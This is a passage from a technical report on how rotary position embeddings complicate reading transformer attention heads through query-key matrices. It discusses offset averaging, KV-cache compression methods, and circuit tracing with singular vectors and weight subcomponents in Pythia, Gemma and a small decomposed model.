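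Other features of the setup limit what it can show about large models. Franco and colleagues decided in advance which pairs the head should match and how each score should depend on distance. The result shows that gradient descent will find slow blocks for position-independent matches when the training signal rewards such matches, but not how often language data rewards them. The head also had to fit only four pairs into ten dimensions. When they gave a non-rotary head more pairs than dimensions, the pairs with the lowest target scores ended up sharing the smallest singular vector.

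The toy model also has a larger share of slow blocks than a real head. Three of its five blocks rotate less than half a turn over the whole context, compared with 14 of 64 in a Llama 2 head over 4,096 tokens. The appendix's title is limited to the claim that alignment "can occur" under rotary embeddings, and the text describes the study as preliminary, which seems right. Researchers have also used singular vectors to trace attention in real rotary models, where nobody knows the true features.

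### Averaging the offset family

The objection to M_0 is that it describes a distance of zero, and a natural response is to average over the distances that the head will actually meet. Since M_τ is a sum of fixed cosine and sine parts, averaging it only requires averaging the numbers in front of them. For offsets spread evenly from 0 to N, and treating τ as continuous,

mean of cos(τθ) = (1/N) ∫₀ᴺ cos(τθ) dτ = sin(Nθ)/(Nθ)

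mean of sin(τθ) = (1/N) ∫₀ᴺ sin(τθ) dτ = (1 − cos Nθ)/(Nθ)

Real offsets are whole numbers, but for N = 1,024 summing instead of integrating changes these values by only about 0.001. The averaged matrix is therefore

M̄ = Σ_j [ sin(Nθ_j)/(Nθ_j) · S_j − (1 − cos Nθ_j)/(Nθ_j) · T_j ]

For a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000 and N = 1,024, some of the 64 blocks come out as follows:

| Block | Tokens per turn | Mean cosine | Mean sine |
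|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 628 | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 1,987 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| 44 | 3,533 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 56 | 19,869 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Only the 20 slowest blocks, 44 to 63, keep more than half of their cosine part. In a block that completes many turns within the window, the cosine is negative about as often as it is positive, so the contributions cancel in the average.

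Besides removing the fast blocks from M_0, averaging changes some of the blocks that remain. In block 40, nearly everything left is the sine part, which M_0 does not contain. The mean of e^{iτθ} is e^{iNθ/2} multiplied by sin(Nθ/2)/(Nθ/2), so the average contains each block as it is at offset 512, the middle of the window, scaled down by the second factor. By this measure, which combines the cosine and sine parts, 25 blocks keep more than half of their strength.

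### What happens to a previous-token head

Any single matrix gives a pair of vectors the same score regardless of their positions, so neither M_0 nor M̄ can represent a content-independent preference for the previous token. Averaging over offsets also removes the weights that produce this preference.

Suppose a previous-token head needs the score at offset 1 to be 5 higher than at offset 2, enough for the previous token to dominate. Moving one token further away changes a block's contribution by at most its amplitude times θ_j. For block 44, θ is 0.0018, so it alone would need an amplitude of about 2,800. Even if the 20 slowest blocks had equal amplitudes and each contributed its maximum change, each would need an amplitude of about 400. The fastest block can produce the difference with an amplitude of about 11, although other fast blocks then have to suppress its next peak, six tokens further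 back. The preference therefore has to come from fast blocks, which M̄ reduces to almost nothing. A singular value decomposition of M̄ would show what is in the head's slow blocks, even if that is irrelevant to what the head does.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism*, encountered this effect while trying to speed up attention over long texts. A common shortcut splits the text into chunks of 128 tokens, averages the rotated queries and the rotated keys in each chunk, and uses the dot products of these averages to choose which pairs of chunks to compute in full. The dot product of a mean query and a mean key is the mean of all 128 × 128 scores between the two chunks, so this dot product is also an average over a window of offsets.

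If the content of a chunk is roughly constant, averaging its rotated vectors shrinks block j by a factor of

|sin(Bθ_j/2)| / (B sin(θ_j/2)), where B = 128

which is the whole-number version of the factor above. For Qwen3-8B, with a base of one million, Wang and colleagues calculated that it wipes out roughly the first 30 dimensions, or 15 blocks. They then measured the model's queries. In those dimensions the typical size of an entry was about 1.0 before averaging and about 0.1 afterwards, so the model had been using them. The shortcut consequently missed diagonal stripes in the attention pattern, which are the mark of heads that attend at a fixed offset. (*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) links the stripes to the same blocks: removing the high frequencies weakened them in all three models it tested.)

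To fix this, they scored the fast and slow dimensions separately, rescaled each group to make up for the shrinkage, and kept every chunk that either group selected. This closely matched the accuracy of full attention and ran up to 5.1 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. Rescaling works here because a chunk is short enough that a weak signal from the fast blocks remains. Much less would remain to amplify over a window of thousands of tokens.

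### The window and the weighting

The averaged matrix also depends on the window length the analyst chooses, which has nothing to do with the head's weights. For the same head as before, 34 blocks keep more than half of their cosine part with a window of 128 tokens, 20 with 1,024 and 10 with 4,096. Averaging over Llama 2's full training context of 4,096 tokens therefore gives a matrix built largely from the slowest-rotating sixth of the head's blocks.

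There is also no obvious way to weight the offsets. Equal weights are simple, but a text of N tokens contains many more pairs of neighbours than pairs at opposite ends. Weighting each offset τ by the number of times it occurs, N − τ, changes the mean cosine to the square of sin(Nθ/2)/(Nθ/2). With N = 1,024, this raises the number of blocks with a mean cosine above one half only from 20 to 22.

Weighting by powers of two makes a much bigger difference. Block 32 has a mean cosine of 0.54 over the offsets 1, 2, 4, ..., 1,024, compared with −0.07 under equal weights over the same range. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the block is prominent in the averaged matrix or nearly absent. The fastest block's mean cosine stays close to zero either way, at −0.10.

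### Why an average score doesn't give average attention

Even with the right window and weights, M̄ would give only the head's average score, but attention depends on the exponential of each token's score. Suppose a query can choose among 1,024 tokens, and the head gives a score of 10 to the previous token and 0 to all the others. The softmax then puts 95.6 percent of the attention on the previous token. The average score over the 1,024 offsets is about 0.01, and assigning that average to every token would give each one about 0.1 percent of the attention.

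The average of an exponential is always at least as large as the exponential of the average, and often much larger, because exponentials exaggerate peaks. For example, a fast block with an amplitude of 5 contributes 5 cos(τθ + φ) to the score. Over many turns this term averages to 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, but the average of the term's exponential is about 27. The error from averaging first matters less when every key has a similar amplitude in the fast blocks, because a factor that all keys share cancels in the softmax. It matters most when some keys have strong fast components and others don't.

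One could average the attention weights instead of the scores, but the result could not be expressed as a single matrix, because attention weights depend on all the other tokens competing for the same query, and therefore on the text.

### Averaged rotations in cache compression

Engineers have a practical reason to average over offsets anyway. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which becomes very large for long texts. Discarding the keys that later tokens won't attend to would save memory, but the queries that determine which keys those are don't exist yet.

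Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, estimate them. They observe that the stream vectors at a layer roughly follow a normal distribution, with some mean μ and covariance Σ, so the head's queries do too. The rotation is a complication, because each future query will have its own angle. They replace it with R̄, the average of the rotation matrices for the next 512 positions. For a stored, already rotated key k, the expected value of the exponentiated score is then

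exp( μ̄ᵀk/√d + kᵀΣ̄k/(2d) ), where μ̄ = R̄W_Qμ and Σ̄ = R̄W_QΣW_QᵀR̄ᵀ

The first term is the score that the average query would give the key. The second corrects for the exponential by giving a higher value to a key that lies in a direction where queries vary a lot, since a few queries may match it very well. The method normalises these values over all keys, multiplies each by the size of the stored value vector, and discards the tokens with the lowest results.

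This handles the exponential correctly for variation in content but not for variation in position. It averages the rotation before taking the exponential, so a fast-rotating block shrinks in both μ̄ and Σ̄, and the key's component in that block has little effect.

The method nevertheless works well. On Ruler, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 95.3 with its full cache on texts of 4,000 tokens, 94.7 with half the cache removed, and 88.3 with three quarters removed. With half removed, two methods that rank tokens by the attention they have already received, TOVA and SnapKV, scored 77.6 and 55.7. The comparison slightly disadvantages SnapKV, which normally uses the user's question to select tokens, because Devoto and colleagues withheld the question from all methods. On Llama 3.1 8B with 90 percent of the cache removed, their method scored only 30.6, while KeyDiff, which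 compares keys only with one another, scored 61.1.

Averaging is less of a problem for this method than for reading a head. The window is short and the model's base is high, so by the combined measure 41 of the 64 blocks in a Qwen3-8B head keep more than half of their strength in R̄. The method only has to rank keys, and moderate errors in the scores leave much of a ranking intact. It also takes μ and Σ from activations, so it is not a weight-only analysis. Good benchmark results therefore show that R̄ retains enough to sort useful tokens from useless ones, but they are weak evidence that W_QᵀR̄ᵀW_K describes what a head matches.

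*TriAttention* (2026), another compression method, uses the exact rotation for each future distance and averages only the resulting scores. It takes a head's mean query from sample text and calculates the score a stored key would get from that query at distances increased by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 65,536 tokens. A second term depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors but not on distance. With Qwen3-8B and a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 42.1 percent with the complete method and 18.8 percent without the distance-dependent term.

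The spacing of the distances mattered almost as much. In a separate comparison, doubling the distance at each step gave 45.8 percent, and evenly spaced distances gave 28.7 percent. *TriAttention* attributes the gap to the need for denser sampling of nearby positions. Both versions used the same model weights, and W_Q and W_K contain no information about how often each offset will occur in a head's input.

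## Tracing attention with singular vectors in Pythia and Gemma

In the toy experiment of Franco and colleagues, a head's singular vectors pointed along features that the experimenters already knew. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers treat the singular vectors as candidate features. They pick one attention link, where a head attends strongly from one token to another, and look for the few singular directions that account for it.

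Work on models without rotary embeddings suggested that singular vectors could help trace attention. *Talking Heads* (2024) used singular value decomposition to find the channels through which heads in different layers communicate. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom handed a ball to" with "Anna". They found that the signals passing between heads often occupy only a few singular vectors. Extending the approach to rotary models such as Pythia and Gemma requires choosing which query-key matrix to decompose.

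### Attention-causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) built a circuit-tracing method on this idea, attention-causal communication (ACC). For a given link, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace of the residual stream such that the head would not have attended if those components had not written to that subspace.

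The softmax makes this difficult, because a link's attention weight depends on every competing key. In their poster for *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace the weight with relative attention, the link's score minus the average score of the query's other keys. Relative attention is positive whenever the link gets more than an equal share of the attention. It is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into one term per singular direction. Each term splits again into one part per earlier component, because the residual stream is the sum of those components' outputs. ACC keeps the fewest directions, and then the fewest components, that add up to the total.

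For rotary models, ACC used a separate matrix for each offset (M_τ in this report's notation). This is faithful to the model, but each offset then needs its own singular value decomposition. The keys that a query can attend to are also all at different offsets, so a singular direction that matters for one key has no exact counterpart for another.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a revised method, ACC++, which uses one matrix per head. It traces the query side of a link in four steps:

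1. Choose a head and a link with high attention. For IOI, "high" means at least 2.5 times an equal share.
2. Write the stream vector at the query token as a sum of the outputs of earlier components (the token embedding, attention heads and MLP layers).
3. Project each output onto each of the head's query-side singular vectors. Every pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the link.

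The key side works the same way, except that removing a candidate removes it from all the competing keys at once. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which raises all the scores from zero to their real values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way. A candidate that raises every key's score equally gets a total of zero.

To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, traces their links, and repeats the process for each attention head it finds. It does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. The procedure needs only one run of the model on the prompt.

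### Moving the rotation into the inputs

A single matrix can give the right scores at every offset if the analyst changes the stream vectors first. The proof uses the pseudoinverse W_Q⁺. When W_Q has full rank, W_QW_Q⁺ = I, which means that for any query there is a stream vector that produces it. W_Q⁺ returns the shortest one. Now define

B_m = W_Q⁺R_mW_Q

C_n = W_K⁺R_nW_K

Multiplying W_Q by B_mx_m gives W_QW_Q⁺R_mW_Qx_m = R_mW_Qx_m, so B_mx_m is a stream vector whose unrotated query equals the rotated query of x_m. C_nx_n does the same for the key. It follows that

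(B_mx_m)ᵀM_0(C_nx_n) = (R_mW_Qx_m)ᵀ(R_nW_Kx_n) = x_mᵀM_τx_n

The left side contains only the zero-offset product, but it equals the model's score at any offset. (The paper writes stream vectors as rows, so its version of B_m is W_QR^dW_Q⁺, where d is the query's position.) Adding W_Q⁺b_Q to the stream vector before applying B_m reproduces a query bias b_Q, and key biases can be handled the same way. Pythia needs both the biases and the rotation.

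The proof would fail if W_Q did not have full rank. Suppose a two-dimensional head could only produce queries along its first axis. Rotating a query by 90 degrees would place it along the second axis, and no stream vector could produce that query without the rotation.

A matrix close to losing rank would cause a milder problem, in which the pseudoinverse magnifies rounding errors. The usual measure of this risk is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports condition numbers below 1,000, and usually far below, for every W_Q and W_K in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Even at 1,000, single-precision arithmetic would keep about four of its seven significant digits.

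The identity holds in practice and has an advantage over using a separate matrix for each offset. For a given query, every competing key is scored through the same set of query-side directions, which is required for comparing keys under the softmax.

### The directions a head reads now depend on position

The rotation is still there, however. Writing M_0 as a sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ splits the score into terms

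σᵢ(uᵢ · B_mx_m)(vᵢ · C_nx_n) = σᵢ(B_mᵀuᵢ · x_m)(C_nᵀvᵢ · x_n)

The singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are fixed, but earlier components write to the actual residual stream, where the relevant directions are B_mᵀuᵢ and C_nᵀvᵢ. These directions change with the positions m and n.

They change even when the offset stays the same. Take a head with a two-dimensional stream, a quarter turn per token, W_K = I and W_Q = diag(2, 1). Then M_0 = diag(2, 1), and its singular directions are the two axes. Let a token with the vector (1, 0) attend to itself. The score is 2 wherever the token is, but it splits differently:

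| Position | Changed query-side input | Changed key-side input | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The first singular direction accounts for the whole score at position 0, and the second does at position 1. Inserting one token at the start of the text would therefore change the explanation of this link without changing what the head does. Counting positions from the query token instead of the start of the text would avoid this without losing accuracy, since only the difference between the positions affects the score.

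The choice of M_0 is itself arbitrary. For any fixed offset c,

(B_{m−c}x_m)ᵀM_c(C_nx_n) = x_mᵀM_τx_n

because turning by m − c steps and then by c steps is the same as turning by m steps. M_c thus also gives exact scores with one decomposition per head, but generally has different singular vectors. In the example, M_0 pairs the query direction (1, 0) with the key direction (1, 0), whereas M_1 pairs it with (0, 1).

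The middle matrix need not even come from the offset family. Any invertible d by d matrix G gives

(W_Q⁺(Gᵀ)⁻¹R_mW_Qx_m)ᵀ (W_QᵀGW_K) (C_nx_n) = x_mᵀM_τx_n

and for one choice of G, all the nonzero singular values of W_QᵀGW_K are equal, so no direction stands out at all. The same trick works in a head without rotation, but there W_QᵀW_K has a special status as the matrix that gives the right scores for the stream vectors as they are. In a rotary head, no single matrix has that status at every offset. The exact scores in ACC++ are therefore no evidence that the singular vectors of M_0 are the right directions to look at.

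### Evidence for the chosen directions

The toy rotary head's features aligned with the singular vectors of M_0, which is some evidence that singular vectors align with features more generally. If they do, and a link depends on only a few features, then only a few singular directions should contribute much to the link's relative attention. Franco and colleagues also tested this prediction on Pythia-160M, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training.

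Franco and colleagues used an IOI prompt and the heads that earlier work had identified as part of the IOI circuit. Early in training, the contributions were spread over many directions. By the end, one to four of the 64 directions were typically enough to account for a link's relative attention, although some heads remained much less sparse. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, so the sparsity isn't simply due to a few dominant directions. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

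This is good evidence that the singular vectors are better than random directions. It doesn't show whether offset 0 is better than, say, offset 5. To test that, we would have to decompose the same links using several offsets and compare the sparsity. Pythia is also a lenient test of offset 0, because it rotates only 16 of the 64 dimensions in each head, and the other 48 contribute the same matrix to M_0 and M_5.

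Gemma-2 2B rotates all 256 dimensions of its heads, so the choice matters more there. Over 20 tokens, roughly the length of an IOI prompt, 62 of the 128 blocks turn less than ten degrees, so M_0 is still a reasonable choice for a head that matches queries to keys in those blocks. It is harder to justify for heads that rely on blocks that rotate quickly, or for much longer texts.

### Smaller circuits

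ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives these averages for IOI, where a node is a component at a particular token position and an edge is a signal between two nodes:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
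| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The number of edges fell by 76 percent in GPT-2, 58 percent in Pythia and 97 percent in Gemma. On a second task, predicting a gendered pronoun, the average circuit in Gemma shrank from 806 edges to 7.

The smaller circuits still seem to contain the important parts. They overlap with previously published circuits about as much as ACC's do. Removing ACC++ signals also changed performance on IOI more than removing random ones, even though the edited stream vectors had a cosine similarity close to 0.99 with the originals.

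The reduction is probably due mainly to changes other than the single matrix. ACC++ also considers each pair of a component and a direction separately, and it measures effects on the real attention weight instead of a linear substitute. These changes must be why the circuits shrank in GPT-2, which has no rotation. In Pythia and Gemma they came together with the switch to one matrix, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. But Pythia, which has rotation, had the smallest reduction of the three models.

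The circuits can be easy to interpret. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma correctly continues with "Austin". In the traced circuit, an MLP layer writes a signal at "is" that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to tokens with geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves information about Austin to the end of the prompt.

The dependence on position could make comparisons of circuits across prompts misleading. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* groups the circuits for 3,000 IOI prompts by how many combinations of edge and singular vector they share. The prompts cover 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. GPT-2's circuits split neatly by name order, Pythia's grouped mainly by wording, and Gemma's followed neither pattern closely.

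The paper concludes that Pythia is more sensitive to surface wording. This may be true, but different wordings also put the names at different positions, and in a rotary head this alone can change which singular vectors a link uses, so some of the grouping may come from the method. Shifted positions can't explain all of it, since the paper also finds differences between wordings of equal length. One of Pythia's heads attends an extra time when the prompt contains "were commuting to" instead of "were working at", apparently because this adds a second "to". Repeating the comparison with positions counted from the query token would help show how much of the grouping comes from the method.

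### How many signals are interpretable

The ACC++ study traced 100 IOI prompts per model and used language models to test whether humans could interpret the signals. For each signal, it searched a large text collection, split into 32-token chunks, for the 40 token pairs that matched the signal most strongly. One language model wrote a short description of what these examples had in common. A second model judged whether the description fitted each of 40 examples, half of them from the top matches and half chosen at random.

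A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for top matches than for random examples, after correcting for the number of signals tested. This fairly low bar separates signals from noise but doesn't require the description to be precise.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals tested | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
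| Interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Judge's median accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| Dimensions per head | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Rotated dimensions per head | 0 | 16 | 256 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a model's activations into features, had a median accuracy of 0.76 in earlier work.

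The share of interpretable signals falls as the number of rotated dimensions rises, and rotation could plausibly cause this. The search for matching examples uses the changed inputs B_mx_m and C_nx_n, so a signal corresponds to a different stream direction at each position in the chunk. Its top examples could then mix unrelated content that happened to be at the right positions, and no short description would fit them all.

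But three models are far too few to single out rotation as the cause. Gemma is also more than ten times the size of the other two, with over twice as many layers and four times as many dimensions per head. Its signals might be more abstract or specialised. The largest fall, 19 percentage points, is between Pythia and Gemma, which both use rotary embeddings. GPT-2 and Pythia are closer in size, but they differ in both training data and how they encode position.

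The judge's mistakes are also inconclusive. It accepted a median of 85 percent of the top examples for GPT-2 and Pythia and 80 percent for Gemma. The models differed more in how often it wrongly accepted random examples. Judging by the median scores, it did so roughly 40 percent of the time for GPT-2, 52 percent for Pythia and 58 percent for Gemma. The descriptions for Gemma were evidently too broad. This could be because rotation mixed unrelated examples together, or because the describing model fell back on generalities when it didn't understand a pattern.

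A test within one model would be more informative. If rotation is responsible, Gemma's signals should become easier to describe when the search compares only examples at the same pair of positions, because B_m and C_n are then the same for every example.

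## Plotting weight interactions offset by offset in a decomposed language model

ACC++ keeps one query-key matrix fixed, so the stream directions that matter to a head change with position. Since the outer factors of M_τ = W_QᵀR_τᵀW_K are the same at every offset, one can instead keep the stream directions fixed and let the strength of each match change with the offset. If W_Q and W_K are sums of simple pieces, each pair of query and key pieces has one score per offset, and a researcher can plot these scores as a curve.

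In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) plotted such curves for a small language model. They had first trained a decomposition of its weight matrices into pieces that each do a small part of the model's computation.

### The model and its subcomponents

The model has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The context is 512 tokens, and the training text came from The Pile, a large public dataset. The model uses rotary embeddings, but the paper's list of model settings doesn't include the base. With the common base of 10,000, 31 of a head's 64 frequency blocks would complete at least one turn within the context, and the slowest would turn about 3 degrees.

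Bushnaq and colleagues write each of the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_cV_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads its input along V_c and writes its output along U_c. Its activation on a stream vector x is V_c · x. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions must be perpendicular and depend only on the matrix. Subcomponents can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, and training selects them for their effect on the model's output.

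During this training, an auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing subcomponents with an importance of 0, fully or partially and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. The training procedure tests both random combinations and combinations chosen adversarially to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that few subcomponents are important at each token.

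The decomposed model has 9,972 subcomponents in regular use, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Layer 1 has only 15 in its query matrix and 48 in its key matrix. Each of these matrices stacks the weights of all six heads, so a query subcomponent reads one direction in the residual stream but writes a separate 128-dimensional vector, U^h_{Q,c}, to each head h. A single subcomponent can therefore act in several heads, and most of those in layer 1 have sizeable weights in more than one.

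### Scoring a pair at each offset

Substituting the two sums into M_τ gives, for head h,

M_τ ≈ Σ_{c,c′} V_{Q,c} [(U^h_{Q,c})ᵀ R_τᵀ U^h_{K,c′}] V_{K,c′}ᵀ

The expression in square brackets is one number for each offset and each pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′. (The paper writes the rotation as R_τ, which corresponds to R_τᵀ in the convention used here.) It isn't yet a usable measure, because the same subcomponent can have many different U's and V's. Doubling U_c and halving V_c leaves U_cV_cᵀ unchanged but doubles the bracket, and reversing both vectors changes the bracket's sign. Bushnaq and colleagues remove both ambiguities in their Static Interaction Strength:

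strength(c, c′, τ, h) = s_c s_{c′} ‖V_{Q,c}‖ ‖V_{K,c′}‖ (U^h_{Q,c})ᵀ R_τᵀ U^h_{K,c′}

Multiplying by the lengths of the V's accounts for the scale. The signs s_c and s_{c′}, each +1 or −1, can't come from the weights, because whether a pair raises or lowers the score depends on whether real stream vectors tend to point along V_c or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they "cheat slightly" here by using text. They run the model, average each subcomponent's activation, and keep only the sign of the average. They specify in the web version that the average covers only tokens where the subcomponent is causally important.

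The sign of a subcomponent's activation matters in practice. In a separate experiment, they edited an MLP subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, to make the model complete every emoticon with an "o". The subcomponent's activation is negative on those characters, so they had to write the opposite of the direction for "o".

With both corrections, the strength is the amount that the pair adds to the attention score when each token's stream vector has length one and lies along the subcomponent's reading direction, pointing the way that gives the activation its usual sign. For example, suppose a head has one frequency block that makes a quarter turn per token, with U_Q = (1, 0) and U_K = (0, 1). If the V's have lengths 2 and 3 and both signs are positive, the strength is 0 at offset 0, 6 at offset 1, 0 at offset 2 and −6 at offset 3. This pair favours the previous token,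 which the zero-offset product alone would not show. If the key subcomponent's usual activation were negative, the strengths would change sign and the pair would favour the token three places back.

One sign per subcomponent isn't always enough. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The curve for such a subcomponent has the right sign for only one of the roles.

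### Why the heads have separate scales

Each head applies its own softmax, so a pair's influence depends on the other contributions to that head's scores. A strength of 3 could decide where one head attends but make little difference in another, where the other pairs' strengths range over 30. To compare strengths between heads, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore standardise them by subtracting the head's mean strength and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken over all pairs and offsets.

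Standardising the strengths within each head is a good way to find the pairs that stand out, but it makes the plots easy to misread. A negative value means only that the pair is below the head's average, so it may still raise the score. The paper also goes too far in calling differences of scale between heads irrelevant. If all of a head's scores double, the ratio between any two of its attention weights is squared, so a head with large raw strengths attends more selectively than one with small ones, a difference that standardised curves hide. The six heads of a layer also receive the same stream vectors, so the raw strengths would be better for finding the head where a pair affects the scores most.

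### The curves in layer 1

Layer 1 has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs, each with one curve per head. Bushnaq and colleagues plot all the curves, with the ten strongest pairs in colour and the rest in grey. Some curves change greatly with the offset, while others are almost flat.

For a pair with a flat curve, any member of the offset family would give about the same answer, including the zero-offset product. Its effect on the score depends only on whether the right tokens are present. Of the pairs whose curves vary, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss four in detail:

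| Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Tokens that activate the key subcomponent | Static Interaction Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 329 | Nearly all | High at small offsets, weak or negative further away, in several heads |
| 316 | 119 | Punctuation, brackets, newlines, some common words | Highest at larger offsets in several heads |
| 308 | 218 | "it" | Varies with offset, strongest in head 3, then head 5 |
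| 308 | 485 | "there", "here", "it" | Varies with offset, strongest in head 3, then head 5 |

Query subcomponent 316 appears in two pairs, with opposite trends. It favours nearby tokens when paired with one key subcomponent and more distant punctuation when paired with another. The preferred distance therefore depends on the pair and can't be determined from the query direction alone.

### Previous-token attention, from the weights to a prediction

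In their most complete case study, Bushnaq and colleagues first measured how much attention each head gives to the previous token, both on random tokens and on real text. Head 1 of layer 1 is the clearest previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention at offset 1, but several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that offset.

To find the weights responsible, they looked at the subcomponents with the largest weights, query 316 and key 329. These are also the subcomponents that are most often causally important, query 316 on 96.7 percent of tokens and key 329 on 99.8 percent. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and considerable weights in other heads.

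A previous-token head needs a pair whose activations are both nearly the same on every token, because a rotary score has no term for position alone. The product of the two activations is then nearly constant, so the pair's contribution depends almost entirely on the offset. As expected, the curve for this pair is high at small offsets and low at larger ones, both in head 1 and in other heads.

Two interventions support this interpretation. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference. Query 316 also forms pairs with the other 47 key subcomponents, so this result alone doesn't show that key 329 is involved. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore subtracted only the contribution of the 316–329 pair from the attention scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens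 disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

Heads that attend to the same recent tokens might all copy the same information. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the residual stream varies a lot. The overlap was about the same as for random matrices, or slightly lower. The heads therefore seem to copy different information from the same tokens, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe the effect as weak.

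The behaviour also contributes to the model's predictions. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. This requires information about the opening bracket, three tokens before "v". Bushnaq and colleagues traced which subcomponents matter for this prediction and found, in layer 1, query 316 at "v", keys 329 and 119 at "<", and key 329 at the comma. Information about the bracket thus moves partly through the general attention to recent tokens and partly through the attention to punctuation.

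In layer 2, this information helps activate queries that are more specific to closing brackets and match keys for opening ones. MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 then raise the probability of ">". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the traced output subcomponents of layer 1's attention at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. This shows that layer 1's attention is essential for the prediction, but not how much of the effect is due to the 316–329 pair, because the removed outputs also carry information the other pairs attended to.

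### Where actual text departs from the curves

The second metric, Data-Dependent Interaction Strength, replaces the idealised unit vectors with the stream vectors of a real text:

contribution = (V_{Q,c} · x_m) [(U^h_{Q,c})ᵀ R_τᵀ U^h_{K,c′}] (V_{K,c′} · x_n)

Summed over all pairs, these contributions equal the head's attention score, apart from the division by √d and a small remainder that the subcomponents don't cover. The bracket is the same as in the static metric, so the two metrics can disagree only because of the activations. (To keep one figure readable, the paper abbreviates this formula and omits the rotation. Anyone who implemented the short version literally would be using the zero-offset product at every distance.)

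The static metric doesn't measure whether two subcomponents are ever active in the same text, but for query 308, text confirmed what the weights suggested. This query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". Its activation alone suggests that it should matter on most of them, but it is usually not causally important after "she", "he" or "they". Its strong curves with keys 218 and 485, which respond to "it", "there" and "here", explain why. In "she was", the query has no matching key, so these pairs contribute little. In "it is" or "there are", the match raises the attention score enough to affect the output.

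In the static plot, keys 218 and 485 interact similarly with query 308, most strongly in the same two heads, but on real prompts their roles overlap only partly. In "make it probable", for example, of the two pairs, only the one with key 218 causes attention to "it". The prompts also reveal an error in what the model has learned. The pair with key 218 often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the pair's contribution stays high even at quite large offsets.

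The curves differ most from the actual attention patterns on punctuation. Based on the curves for query 316 and key 119, several heads should attend to distant punctuation, but only head 4 does so over long distances. The other heads attend noticeably only to more recent punctuation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that contributions from other pairs outweigh this one. This is plausible because the 316–329 pair raises the scores of recent tokens in most of the same heads, and the softmax then leaves less attention for distant ones. If so, predicting where a head attends requires the curves of the competing pairs too, even when the curve for one pair is correct.

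Head 1 shows how hard the curves are to interpret by eye. The paper first lists it among the heads where the 316–119 pair is strongest at larger offsets, but later says the pair increases a punctuation token's attention to itself (offset 0). A curve made of many waves can be high at both offset 0 and larger offsets, but the two descriptions suggest quite different functions.

### How much comes from the weights alone

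Once the subcomponents exist, the static metric uses text only to determine one sign for each. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also splits weight matrices into components, but it ranks the interactions between successive components by multiplying the overlap of their directions by an average activation. This gives less prominence to components that rarely occur together, but makes the ranking depend much more on the sample of text.

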